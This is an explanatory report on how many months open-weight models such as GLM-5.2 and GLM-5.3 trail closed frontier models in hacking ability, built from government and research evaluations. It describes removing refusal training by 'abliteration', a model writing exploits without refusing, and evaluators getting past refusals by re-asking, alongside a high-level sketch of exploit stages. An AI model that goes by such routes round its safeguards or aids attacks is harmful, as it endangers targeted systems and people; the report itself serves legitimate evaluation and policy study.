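# How long a lead in AI hacking ability lasts before rivals catch up

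## What the lag is, and why it is counted in months

GLM-5.2 is a large language model that Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released on June 16, 2026. Anyone can download its trained parameters. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office of the US government that tests AI models, took a copy, ran it on its own servers and set it problems in hacking. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) the model comes out about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic had released in February. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) arrived at the same match on its own short hacking tasks, which it reported that July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

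The lag is the time between a leading model first reaching a level of ability and a follower's model reaching it, which here is the four months from February to June. The follower may still be behind the frontier models, meaning the most capable in existence at a given date. These had improved by June, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 clearly weaker at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 was probably the best downloadable model for hacking when it appeared, so no downloadable model had yet matched those two, and their lag was known only to be longer than the time elapsed so far. The lag also depends on the subject tested. Across all its subjects together, CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months in general ability compared with four in hacking.

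States have usually measured an advantage in weapons by counting warheads or aircraft, but AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, and a score on a hacking test can't be converted into military power. Comparing dates avoids part of this problem, because it is possible to establish that in June Z.ai reached roughly the position Anthropic held in February without knowing how dangerous that position was. The months also matter because people can use them. Some strategists see them as time for an attack, while AISI sees them as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best models can find and repair weaknesses before the same ability reaches people nobody supervises.

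### Closed and open-weight models

A trained language model consists mostly of its parameters, or weights, a very large collection of numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and lets others use the model only through its service, if at all. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model.

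Because every request to a closed model passes through the developer's service, the developer can intervene at several points. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company trains GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model, to refuse forbidden hacking requests, applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky, and monitors those users across conversations. A developer can also ban a customer, fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model.

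None of this works on a copy that someone else controls. Refusal training is the one protection that stays with the weights when they are copied, and the new owner can often undo it cheaply, using a method security researchers call abliteration. An attacker would hardly have needed that method with GLM-5.2. The model refused most requests whose criminal purpose was plain, but CAISI recorded no refusals on ten tasks that simply asked for a working exploit (an attack program built on a software flaw).

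CAISI's staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and sent no queries to Z.ai, so Z.ai could not monitor what they asked. A criminal group could do the same. If Z.ai took its files down, existing copies would be unaffected, which is why AISI describes the risk from releasing a dangerous model this way as irreversible. Open weights also have benefits. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending its data to anyone, no supplier can alter or discontinue the model, and researchers can study its inner workings.

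Test scores may greatly overstate the hacking ability that closed models give ordinary customers. CAISI tested the strongest American models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with their outer safeguards switched off, to find out what they were capable of, but the public gets versions with the safeguards on. Someone who downloads an open model gets all of its ability. For a person with bad intentions and no special access, an open release may therefore be the first usable copy of an ability that nominally went on sale months earlier. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and so not neutral, argues more broadly in his newsletter (*Import AI 465*) that most ideas for governing AI assume a small number of companies whose services a regulator can reach, and that powerful open-weight releases invalidate that assumption.

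### From a flaw to an attack

"Hacking ability" covers at least three skills, and a follower can be close behind in one of them and far behind in another.

Vulnerability discovery is finding a flaw in software that someone could abuse. In a typical case, a program sets aside memory for a certain amount of input but never checks that the input fits, so the excess overwrites adjacent memory. People find such flaws by reading the code or by repeatedly feeding the program malformed input until it crashes. The crash proves that the flaw exists, but an attacker who can only crash a program can only interrupt someone's work. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a vulnerability as "not yet an attack".

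Exploit development means turning a software flaw into a working attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) breaks this work into 16 checkable achievements, arranged as a ladder. The benchmark uses V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages. V8 is a hard target because its makers expect attacks. The operating system shuffles where things sit in memory, so an attacker does not know where to aim, and a sandbox confines any damage to a restricted region.

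Roughly, the attacker first gets the browser to run the faulty lines, then makes them misbehave visibly. Turning that misbehaviour into a dependable tool for reading and changing memory inside the fence is much harder. The attacker then has to get outside the fence and learn where things really are. Finally, the attacker redirects the processor itself, and the machine carries out whatever instructions the attacker supplies. This is called arbitrary code execution, and it lets the intruder copy files, collect passwords or install further software, depending on the rights the hijacked program had. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) ranks arbitrary code execution as the most severe outcome in exploit development.

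Testers can check for it fairly strictly. Wang and colleagues place a randomly generated secret where the model has no legitimate way of reading it, and count an attempt as successful only if the model retrieves the secret. A second AI system then reviews the record to check that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one. Both benchmarks start from flaws that are already public. *ExploitGym* supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and *ExploitBench* supplies the fix, from which a model can work out what was wrong. They measure exploit development without discovery, so a good score on either does not show that the model could have found the flaw unaided. Exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, requires both skills.

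An exploit usually gives an intruder access to one machine, but the intruder normally wants something on another. Reaching it means exploring an unfamiliar network, stealing credentials, moving from computer to computer, gaining greater access rights and keeping a plan going for hours. Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack by itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes AISI's range Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing confidential research. The model starts on one computer with a network connection and no account in the company's systems. It has to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research division's Windows machines, and its instructions don't suggest a route. The OpenAI models that AISI ran there formed hypotheses about the defences,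 designed experiments to test them and wrote their own tools.

A range is still a simplified version of a real network. Zero Energy had automatic protection software but no security staff to notice and respond to an intruder, and it lacked the cloud services most organisations now depend on. Failure on a range can also be hard to interpret, since a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan.

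Developers use the same division when they rate how dangerous a model is. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for a model that can produce working zero-day exploits against many well-defended real systems without human help, or that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from beginning to end against well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

### The strategic claim

The lag would matter for crime and ordinary espionage alone. It also features in arguments about war because of the claim that a state with a large enough lead in AI might disable a rival's forces or infrastructure by cyber means before the rival could respond in kind. Jim Mitre, of the research organisation RAND, put this claim to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025 in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked the senators to imagine an AI so good at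 finding and exploiting weaknesses that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the victim unable to launch a cyberstrike of its own. He presented this as a possibility to plan for and did not predict that it would happen.

The reasoning comes from nuclear strategy. Pimpale (2026) explains in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that two nuclear powers deter each other as long as each has weapons that would survive the other's first strike. A first strike that destroyed those weapons would leave the victim at the attacker's mercy, so planners on both sides have always had to consider the possibility. In the cyber version, the first strike uses intrusions into computer networks instead of missiles.

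Authors differ on how much such a strike would have to achieve. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, separate "subnuclear dominance", in which a state overpowers its rivals but their nuclear weapons still deter it, from a "strategic monopoly", which also cancels nuclear deterrence. They put a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure under subnuclear dominance. The victim could not respond in kind but would still have its missiles. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers something nearer to the monopoly, an AI that also shuts down the enemy's command-and-control systems. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) sets a similarly high bar, counting a military advantage as decisive only if it removes a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

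In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani accept that a cyberattack may be the most plausible way to cut a leadership off from its nuclear weapons, because the networks in between are exposed, unlike a bunker 700 metres underground. But they doubt that an attacker could be certain of success. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target, and a strike that is 95 percent effective would still leave the attacker facing nuclear retaliation from whatever remains.

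Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), considers it "plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", provided that AI systems have by then begun to speed up AI research so much that a few months separate human-level machines from far superior ones. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that very advanced AI would overwhelm a rival equipped with today's systems but give no decisive advantage over one whose systems are only slightly behind. The two positions differ over how much AI improves in a month. A rival four months behind has most of the leader's ability if progress is steady, but could be left helpless if progress comes in a sudden burst.

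The lead has to last long enough for someone to use it. If a company holds the lead, its government must first gain access to the model. The government's operators must then find flaws in the systems the rival actually runs, write exploits for them and establish themselves undetected inside the right networks, and its leaders must decide to act. All of this has to happen within the exclusive period, the time in which one state has an offensive ability that its rival lacks. The rival can thwart the plan by acquiring a comparable attacking ability, or by using a comparable model to find and repair its own flaws. It may also act first. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the mere pursuit of such a weapon could tempt rivals to act "before their window closes", so even a lead too short to exploit could cause a crisis if the rival believed in it.

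### Whose lag

The question "how far behind are they?" has different answers for different followers.

One kind of rival is another developer in the leader's own country. AISI found in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 further evidence of the step forward it had already seen in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to a single family of models. Both companies are American, so OpenAI's catching up did not end any period in which only American companies had the capability. It did suggest that Anthropic's result didn't depend on a secret that a well-funded competitor would struggle to rediscover. It also gave anyone trying to steal the capability a second company to target.

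The strategic claim depends on how far behind a rival state's developers are, and outsiders see that lag least well. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it promised to publish the weights by July 27. Until it published them, the rest of the world could use the model only on Moonshot's terms. Eleven days is trivial, but no company is required to publish its weights, and a government could keep a domestic model for its own use indefinitely.

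The remaining group is everyone who can download a model, including criminals, small states and the security teams who defend against them. Their lag is the easiest to observe because it ends on a public date. It also sets an upper limit on the rival state's lag, because that state's agencies can download the same models and its own companies have their models before they publish them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at Graphistry suspected Z.ai of training GLM-5.2 on the outputs of American models, but the limit holds however a company built its model.

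So the four months for GLM-5.2 are the lag for someone who downloads the model. Counted from the same starting date, China's lag was at most four months and may have been shorter. But Anthropic must have had Claude Opus 4.6 for some time before releasing it in February, so counting from the release date understates the lag.

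## How a gap in ability is turned into months

To turn a test score into months, an evaluator looks backwards. Suppose a follower releases a model on date D and the model scores S on some test. The evaluator searches the records of leading models for T, the earliest date on which one of them scored at least S, and subtracts:

lag = D − T

For GLM-5.2, D is June 16, 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 5, so the lag is 131 days, or 4.3 months. On AISI's cyber ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on November 24, 2025, so the lag is 204 days, or 6.7 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the same rule to a general index of ability from the ratings company Artificial Analysis, where GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and gets a lag of 3.4 months. D is the same in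 all three calculations, but T differs because GLM-5.2 matched a different leading model on each kind of test.

The lag in months doesn't reflect how far the leaders have advanced since they first reached the rival's score. When GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. If Fable 5 had scored 90, the lag would still have been 3.4 months, because it is measured from the date a leader first reached 51.

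Leading models' scores also rise in jumps, and a follower's score usually falls between those of two successive leaders. If a leader scored 50 in January and its successor scored 55 in March, a follower that scores 51 in June counts as three months behind, because no leader scored 51 or more before March. The follower could equally be described as slightly better than a five-month-old model.

Scores are uncertain too, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as a match. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 on its index, with an uncertainty range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes both GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and GPT-5.5 (158.2, April 2026). Much of the error is common to all models, though, because they took many of the same tests. Epoch AI therefore randomly redraws the test results many times, recalculates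 every model's score each time, and compares models within the same redraw. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the redraws, so the closed model has to be clearly better to count as still ahead. On this rule, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind between January 1 and May 28, 2026. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months on the same scores. CAISI and AISI describe their own matches as "similar" or "comparable" performance, which is probably closer to the first rule than to the second.

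### Many tests, one scale

A single test is a poor basis for comparing models over several years. Easy tests stop distinguishing between the best models, new tests replace them, and few models have scores on all of them. CAISI and Epoch AI both address this with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams in which different students answer different questions.

CAISI uses its simplest form. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

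pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has an even chance of solving a task when its ability, θ, equals the task's difficulty, δ. Neither can be observed directly, so CAISI takes a table of which models solved which tasks and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. A task that only the strongest models solve is rated as hard, and solving it raises a model's estimated ability. The method can also estimate missing results. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no complete run on one of CAISI's hacking tests, so CAISI estimated its score at 32 percent from the tasks it did attempt.

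CAISI scales the result so that 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, as in chess ratings. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91 percent chance. If the weaker model solves a task 10 percent of the time, the stronger one solves it about 53 percent of the time.

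Epoch AI's index rests on the same idea. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The index Epoch AI now publishes combines 41 tests and uses the results of models that took several of them to estimate how hard each test is relative to the others. Its units are arbitrary. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scored all other models relative to those two. CAISI's formula gives every task a curve of the same steepness, but Epoch AI's curves vary in steepness from test to test. When a test has a steep curve, scores rise quickly over a narrow range of ability, so the test stops being useful for comparing the best models sooner than one with a shallow curve.

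CAISI fits a separate scale for hacking alone, and *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes one that Epoch AI built from about fifteen tests. Those tests mostly measure exploit development, so a lag on Epoch AI's scale mainly reflects a lag in writing exploits, and only weakly reflects one in finding vulnerabilities or carrying out whole attacks. This applies to the lag of six to seven months that Barry reports for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

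A scale like this assumes that one number can rank the models, which is only roughly true in hacking. On *ExploitBench*, CAISI measured 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview and 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5. On a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, where the solver proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, GPT-5.5 led by 70.5 to 65.6. The mix of tests therefore partly determines which model a combined score ranks first.

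A more basic criticism is that equal distances on these scales may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ and argues that the modelling assumptions determine the size of its intervals. This matters less for a lag than for a gap in points, because D − T depends only on the order of the models and their dates. Stretching or squeezing parts of the scale would not change it. The criticism does affect claims about how far a model is above a trend line, because the trend depends on the spacing.

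### Horizons and doubling times

Some evaluators express ability as a length of time. They work out how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then calculate the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, called the model's time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes, meaning that the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's own. The calculation again uses item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty, as *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) explains.

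AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If growth is that regular, the ratio between two horizons converts into time:

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings that separate the two models. If the follower has a horizon of 16 minutes and the leader has one of 64 minutes, the leader is two doublings ahead. At 4.7 months per doubling, that is a gap of 9.4 months.

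The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Three months before its February estimate, AISI had put the doubling time at eight months, which would put the same two horizons sixteen months apart. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 5.7 months from the research firm Lyptus Research, which tested models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. At that rate, the gap in the example would be 11.4 months.

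The human times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those. Unlike the backward search, horizons yield a number even when the evaluator has no older leading model to match with the follower. But that number is the time leaders needed to cover the gap at their past pace, and a follower may need more or less.

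### Leads that are still running

The lag, D − T, can be calculated only for a level of ability that a follower has reached. When GLM-5.2 came out, GPT-5.5 had been on sale for 54 days and no follower had matched it, so evaluators could say only that the lag was more than 54 days.

Statisticians call a lead that rivals have not yet closed a censored observation, and leaving it out distorts the average. A medical study that calculated average survival only from patients who had died would make the disease look deadlier than it is, because it would leave out everyone still alive. Suppose rivals have matched four levels of ability after 4, 5, 5 and 6 months, and a fifth level has gone unmatched for 9. The four completed leads average 5 months. The average of all five is at least 5.8 months, and that minimum rises each day the fifth lead continues.

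The distortion is worst after a sudden jump, when the most important lead has not yet ended. AISI warns that its lag of 4 to 7 months, for leading models up to February 2026, does not predict whether open-weight models will replicate the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. On Epoch AI's hacking scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. A follower that usually ran four months behind the trend would need about eleven months to reach that level at its old pace. It could be quicker if the jump came from a technique that others can copy, or slower if the jump needed resources they lack, and the earlier lags don't show which is the case.

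Measuring only on release days misses a smaller effect. Until a better open-weight model comes out, the time since the best one's closed equivalent was released grows by a day each day. GLM-5.2 came out 131 days after its closed equivalent, Opus 4.6. If no better open-weight model had come out by July 16, the best ability anyone could download that day would have been 161 days old. Epoch AI's daily averages include this waiting time, so they measure how old the best downloadable ability is on a typical day. A release-day figure leaves it out and measures how long a given ability took to spread.

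### Which way the errors point

Most of the larger errors make a lag look shorter than it is. Several others make it look longer, but evaluators have checked some of those and found them small.

Saturation, where models score close to the maximum, shortens the measured lag. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test can separate models only if their ability is close to its difficulty. Once the leaders all score close to 100 percent, a follower that reaches the same score appears to match the newest of them. CAISI measured 98.6 percent for GLM-5.2 and 97.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of competition mathematics problems, but on *ExploitBench* GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 38.1. AISI's short hacking tasks are also nearly saturated, and Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones on every attempt.

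AISI responded by building harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The success rate is already too coarse to separate the two Astra models, but they differ in time and cost. According to Help Net Security, the median run took 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A very hard test also can't show how far behind a follower is if it scores zero, because it may be one step short of success or a long way off.

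Public tests also shorten the measured lag, because their questions can end up in training data and developers can tune models towards them. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on CAISI's own private software test it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. Both tests currently behind CAISI's hacking scale are public, so the scale may overstate GLM-5.2's hacking ability when it rates the model level with Opus 4.6.

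A cap on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, limits how long the model can work on a problem. On AISI's ranges, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a low cap tends to hold back the leader more than the follower and make the measured lag shorter. This seems not to have mattered for GLM-5.2 on the short tasks, where it still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the tasks with a limit twenty times higher.

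The models being compared must have equal token budgets, however. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. With Lyptus's own doubling time, the conversion formula gives a lag of ten months between these two results, even though the model is the same. Equal token budgets can also cost different amounts. A range run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developers' listed prices. An attacker with a fixed sum to spend could give the open model more tokens, so a lag measured at equal tokens is somewhat overstated for that attacker.

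The measured lag also grows when testers put too little effort into getting the best performance from the follower's model. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. As a rough indication of the size of this effect, scores in CAISI's mathematics tests were 5 to 10 percent lower without a short instruction that Z.ai recommends for formatting answers.

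Results with the closed models' outer safeguards switched off are the right comparison for a government or developer with full access, but for a member of the public the resulting lag overstates the wait for a usable tool. The open models kept their refusal training during CAISI's and AISI's tests. Each refusal lowers the open model's score and lengthens the measured lag, but there were few. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes declined tasks, mostly ones that involved working out what a finished program does without its source code, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again.

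Compression works in the same direction. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that stores its parameters as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, which saves memory but can make a model worse. It chose that version because Z.ai appears to serve it to customers. To check for damage, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science test and a mathematics test. It did not report a similar check for hacking, where an attempt runs for hundreds of steps and small faults might add up.

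The choice of dates can also make the lag too short or too long. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting flaws. Using the announcement date as D makes the lag too short for people who had to wait for the download. Using the leader's release date as T also makes the lag too short, because it leaves out the time the model spent inside the company. The lag becomes too long if an evaluator matches a follower to a newer, stronger version of a model but uses the earlier version's date as T. AISI, for example, received a newer version of Mythos Preview after its first tests, and this version was the first model to complete both of the ranges AISI then had.

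## What the evaluators have measured

By autumn 2026, AISI, CAISI, Epoch AI and Lyptus Research had each estimated the hacking lag in months. Most of their estimates for open-weight models released that year are between four and seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. Part of the spread comes from the methods, because the four organisations used different tests and different rules for matching a follower to a leader, and did not all test the same followers.

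### GLM-5 and the length of tasks

Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit, grew out of work by Peters, who applied the time-horizon method that the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks to hacking. In its spring 2026 study, the best closed models, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, completed half of the tasks that take a professional a little over three hours. GLM-5, an earlier open-weight model from Z.ai, trailed the closed frontier by 5.7 months, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the findings.

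5.7 months is also Lyptus's estimate of how long the leading models take to double their horizon. If both numbers are right, GLM-5 was one doubling behind, so it could manage tasks that take a professional roughly an hour and a half, about half as long as those the leaders could manage.

The leading models' three-hour horizons assume a budget of two million tokens, as The Decoder notes, and GPT-5.3-Codex had a much longer horizon with ten million. Some of that gain may be luck, because Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, and a second try can only improve the score. But GLM-5's lag would stay at 5.7 months only if it gained as much from the larger budget. AISI has found that newer and stronger models benefit most from extra tokens, which suggests that GLM-5 would gain less. Lyptus's figure may therefore be too short for an attacker who can pay for long runs.

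### Short tasks and a simulated network

AISI published its first public estimate of the lag in July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, V4-Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2. It chose them because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. It gave both the same two kinds of test that it gives closed models.

The short tasks cover finding and exploiting flaws, working out what finished programs do, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI has 96 of them but used 70, so that it could compare the results with those of older models. It sorts them by the experience a person would need:

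| Level | Experience needed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 succeeded about as often at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The match at the expert level is the least certain because that level has only eight tasks, so reliably solving one more would raise a model's score there by 12.5 percentage points.

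To test whole attacks, AISI mainly used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which imitates a company network of about twenty computers in four sections. An intruder has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI thinks this would take a human expert around twenty hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and recorded the average number of steps completed.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and had not been among the leaders in hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this range is therefore more than seven months, so AISI's headline figure of "4 to 7 months" fits GLM-5.2 better.

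AISI gives the range results less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges, although the other ranges pointed the same way. None of the ranges in this study had defenders, protective software or a penalty for setting off alarms, so being easy to detect didn't lower a model's score. If open-weight models are easier to detect, their lag would be longer on a defended network, but these tests can't show whether they are.

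The open-weight models were also much cheaper, which a lag in months doesn't show. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with either Opus model. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

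One full run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about seventy with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts help when failure is partly due to chance, because one of the seventy may succeed even if the average attempt fails, but they help much less when a model gets stuck at the same step every time.

### The match with Claude Opus 4.6

CAISI finished its own assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and published the results on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). The match with Opus 4.6 comes from CAISI's hacking scale, which combines two current tests with two older ones, Cybench and CVE-Bench. The current tests are *ExploitBench*, which covers 41 flaws in the V8 engine, and CTF-Archive, which has 285 difficult capture-the-flag puzzles from a training site run by Arizona State University.

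| Model | *ExploitBench* (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4 | 39.3 |

The standard errors are about one point on *ExploitBench* and three on CTF-Archive. GLM-5.2 is 16.7 points behind Opus 4.8 on *ExploitBench*, many times the margin of error, but only 9.1 points behind on the CTF-Archive puzzles, about twice the margin. The four-month lag is therefore an average over two tests on which GLM-5.2's standing was quite different.

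CAISI and AISI used different problems, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a peculiarity of one test set. AISI wrote its own tasks, and CAISI's current tests are public. Their budgets differed too. On *ExploitBench*, CAISI limited a model to 300 messages per flaw, and on CTF-Archive it allowed one million tokens, counting each token the model read as a small fraction of one it wrote. However, neither result covers long attacks on a network, for which AISI's figure was nearly seven months.

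Some published comparisons use "months behind" more loosely. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a claim by the safety non-profit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 had not matched GPT-5.5, so "a few months" can only be an estimate of how long catching up would take, or an impression of the gap's size.

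### Two figures for GLM-5.3

Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and held back the weights for two weeks. CAISI's assessment appeared on September 17, according to Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it trailed the leading American systems by around four months, according to Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry reports that Epoch AI's hacking scale put the same model's lag at six to seven months in October.

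| Evaluator | Published | Models compared | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight models of January to September 2025, with closed leaders | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Spring 2026 | GLM-5, with the closed frontier | Time horizon at 50 percent success | 5.7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, with Opus 4.5 | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
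| AISI | July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, below Sonnet 4.5 | "The Last Ones" | More than 7 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with Opus 4.5 | "The Last Ones" | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with Opus 4.6 | Scale built from four hacking tests | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | September 2026 | GLM-5.3, with leading US systems | CAISI's hacking assessment | About 4 months |
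| Epoch AI, reported by Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, with the closed frontier | Scale built from about fifteen hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

The disagreement over GLM-5.3 is probably smaller than it looks. Its weights came out at the end of August. A lag of six to seven months would place it around February, when Opus 4.6 came out, and a lag of four months would place it in late April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the two models with the unusually large gains, both came out in April, so the two evaluators appear to differ over whether GLM-5.3 belongs before or after that jump.

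A small difference in a follower's score can change its measured lag by months, because an evaluator matches the follower to the earliest leader that did at least as well. Suppose the best closed model scored 30 in February, the next scored 50 in April, and a follower arrives at the end of August. If the follower scores 30, it is nearly seven months behind. If it scores 31, it is matched to the April model and is less than five months behind. Real scores rose less abruptly because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in between, but with a steep rise in April, a small disagreement about a follower's ability would still lead to a large disagreement about its lag.

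The matching rule can have a similar effect. On Epoch AI's general index, the strict rule gave an average lag two months longer than the lenient one, and two months is most of the gap between the two figures for GLM-5.3. If one evaluator counted from the announcement and the other from the release of the weights, that could account for up to another two weeks.

The choice of tests probably matters less here than elsewhere, since both scales draw heavily on exploit-writing tests. But CAISI and Epoch AI fit different curves to the results, so the same scores can place a model at somewhat different points on the two scales.

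Other tests of GLM-5.3 don't include an estimate of the lag, but some offer evidence about whether it belongs with the models before or after the April jump. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts, compared with 14 percent for Anthropic's Mythos model. That would support CAISI's shorter figure. Anthropic isn't a neutral source, though, because it competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview on the argument that others would soon catch up.

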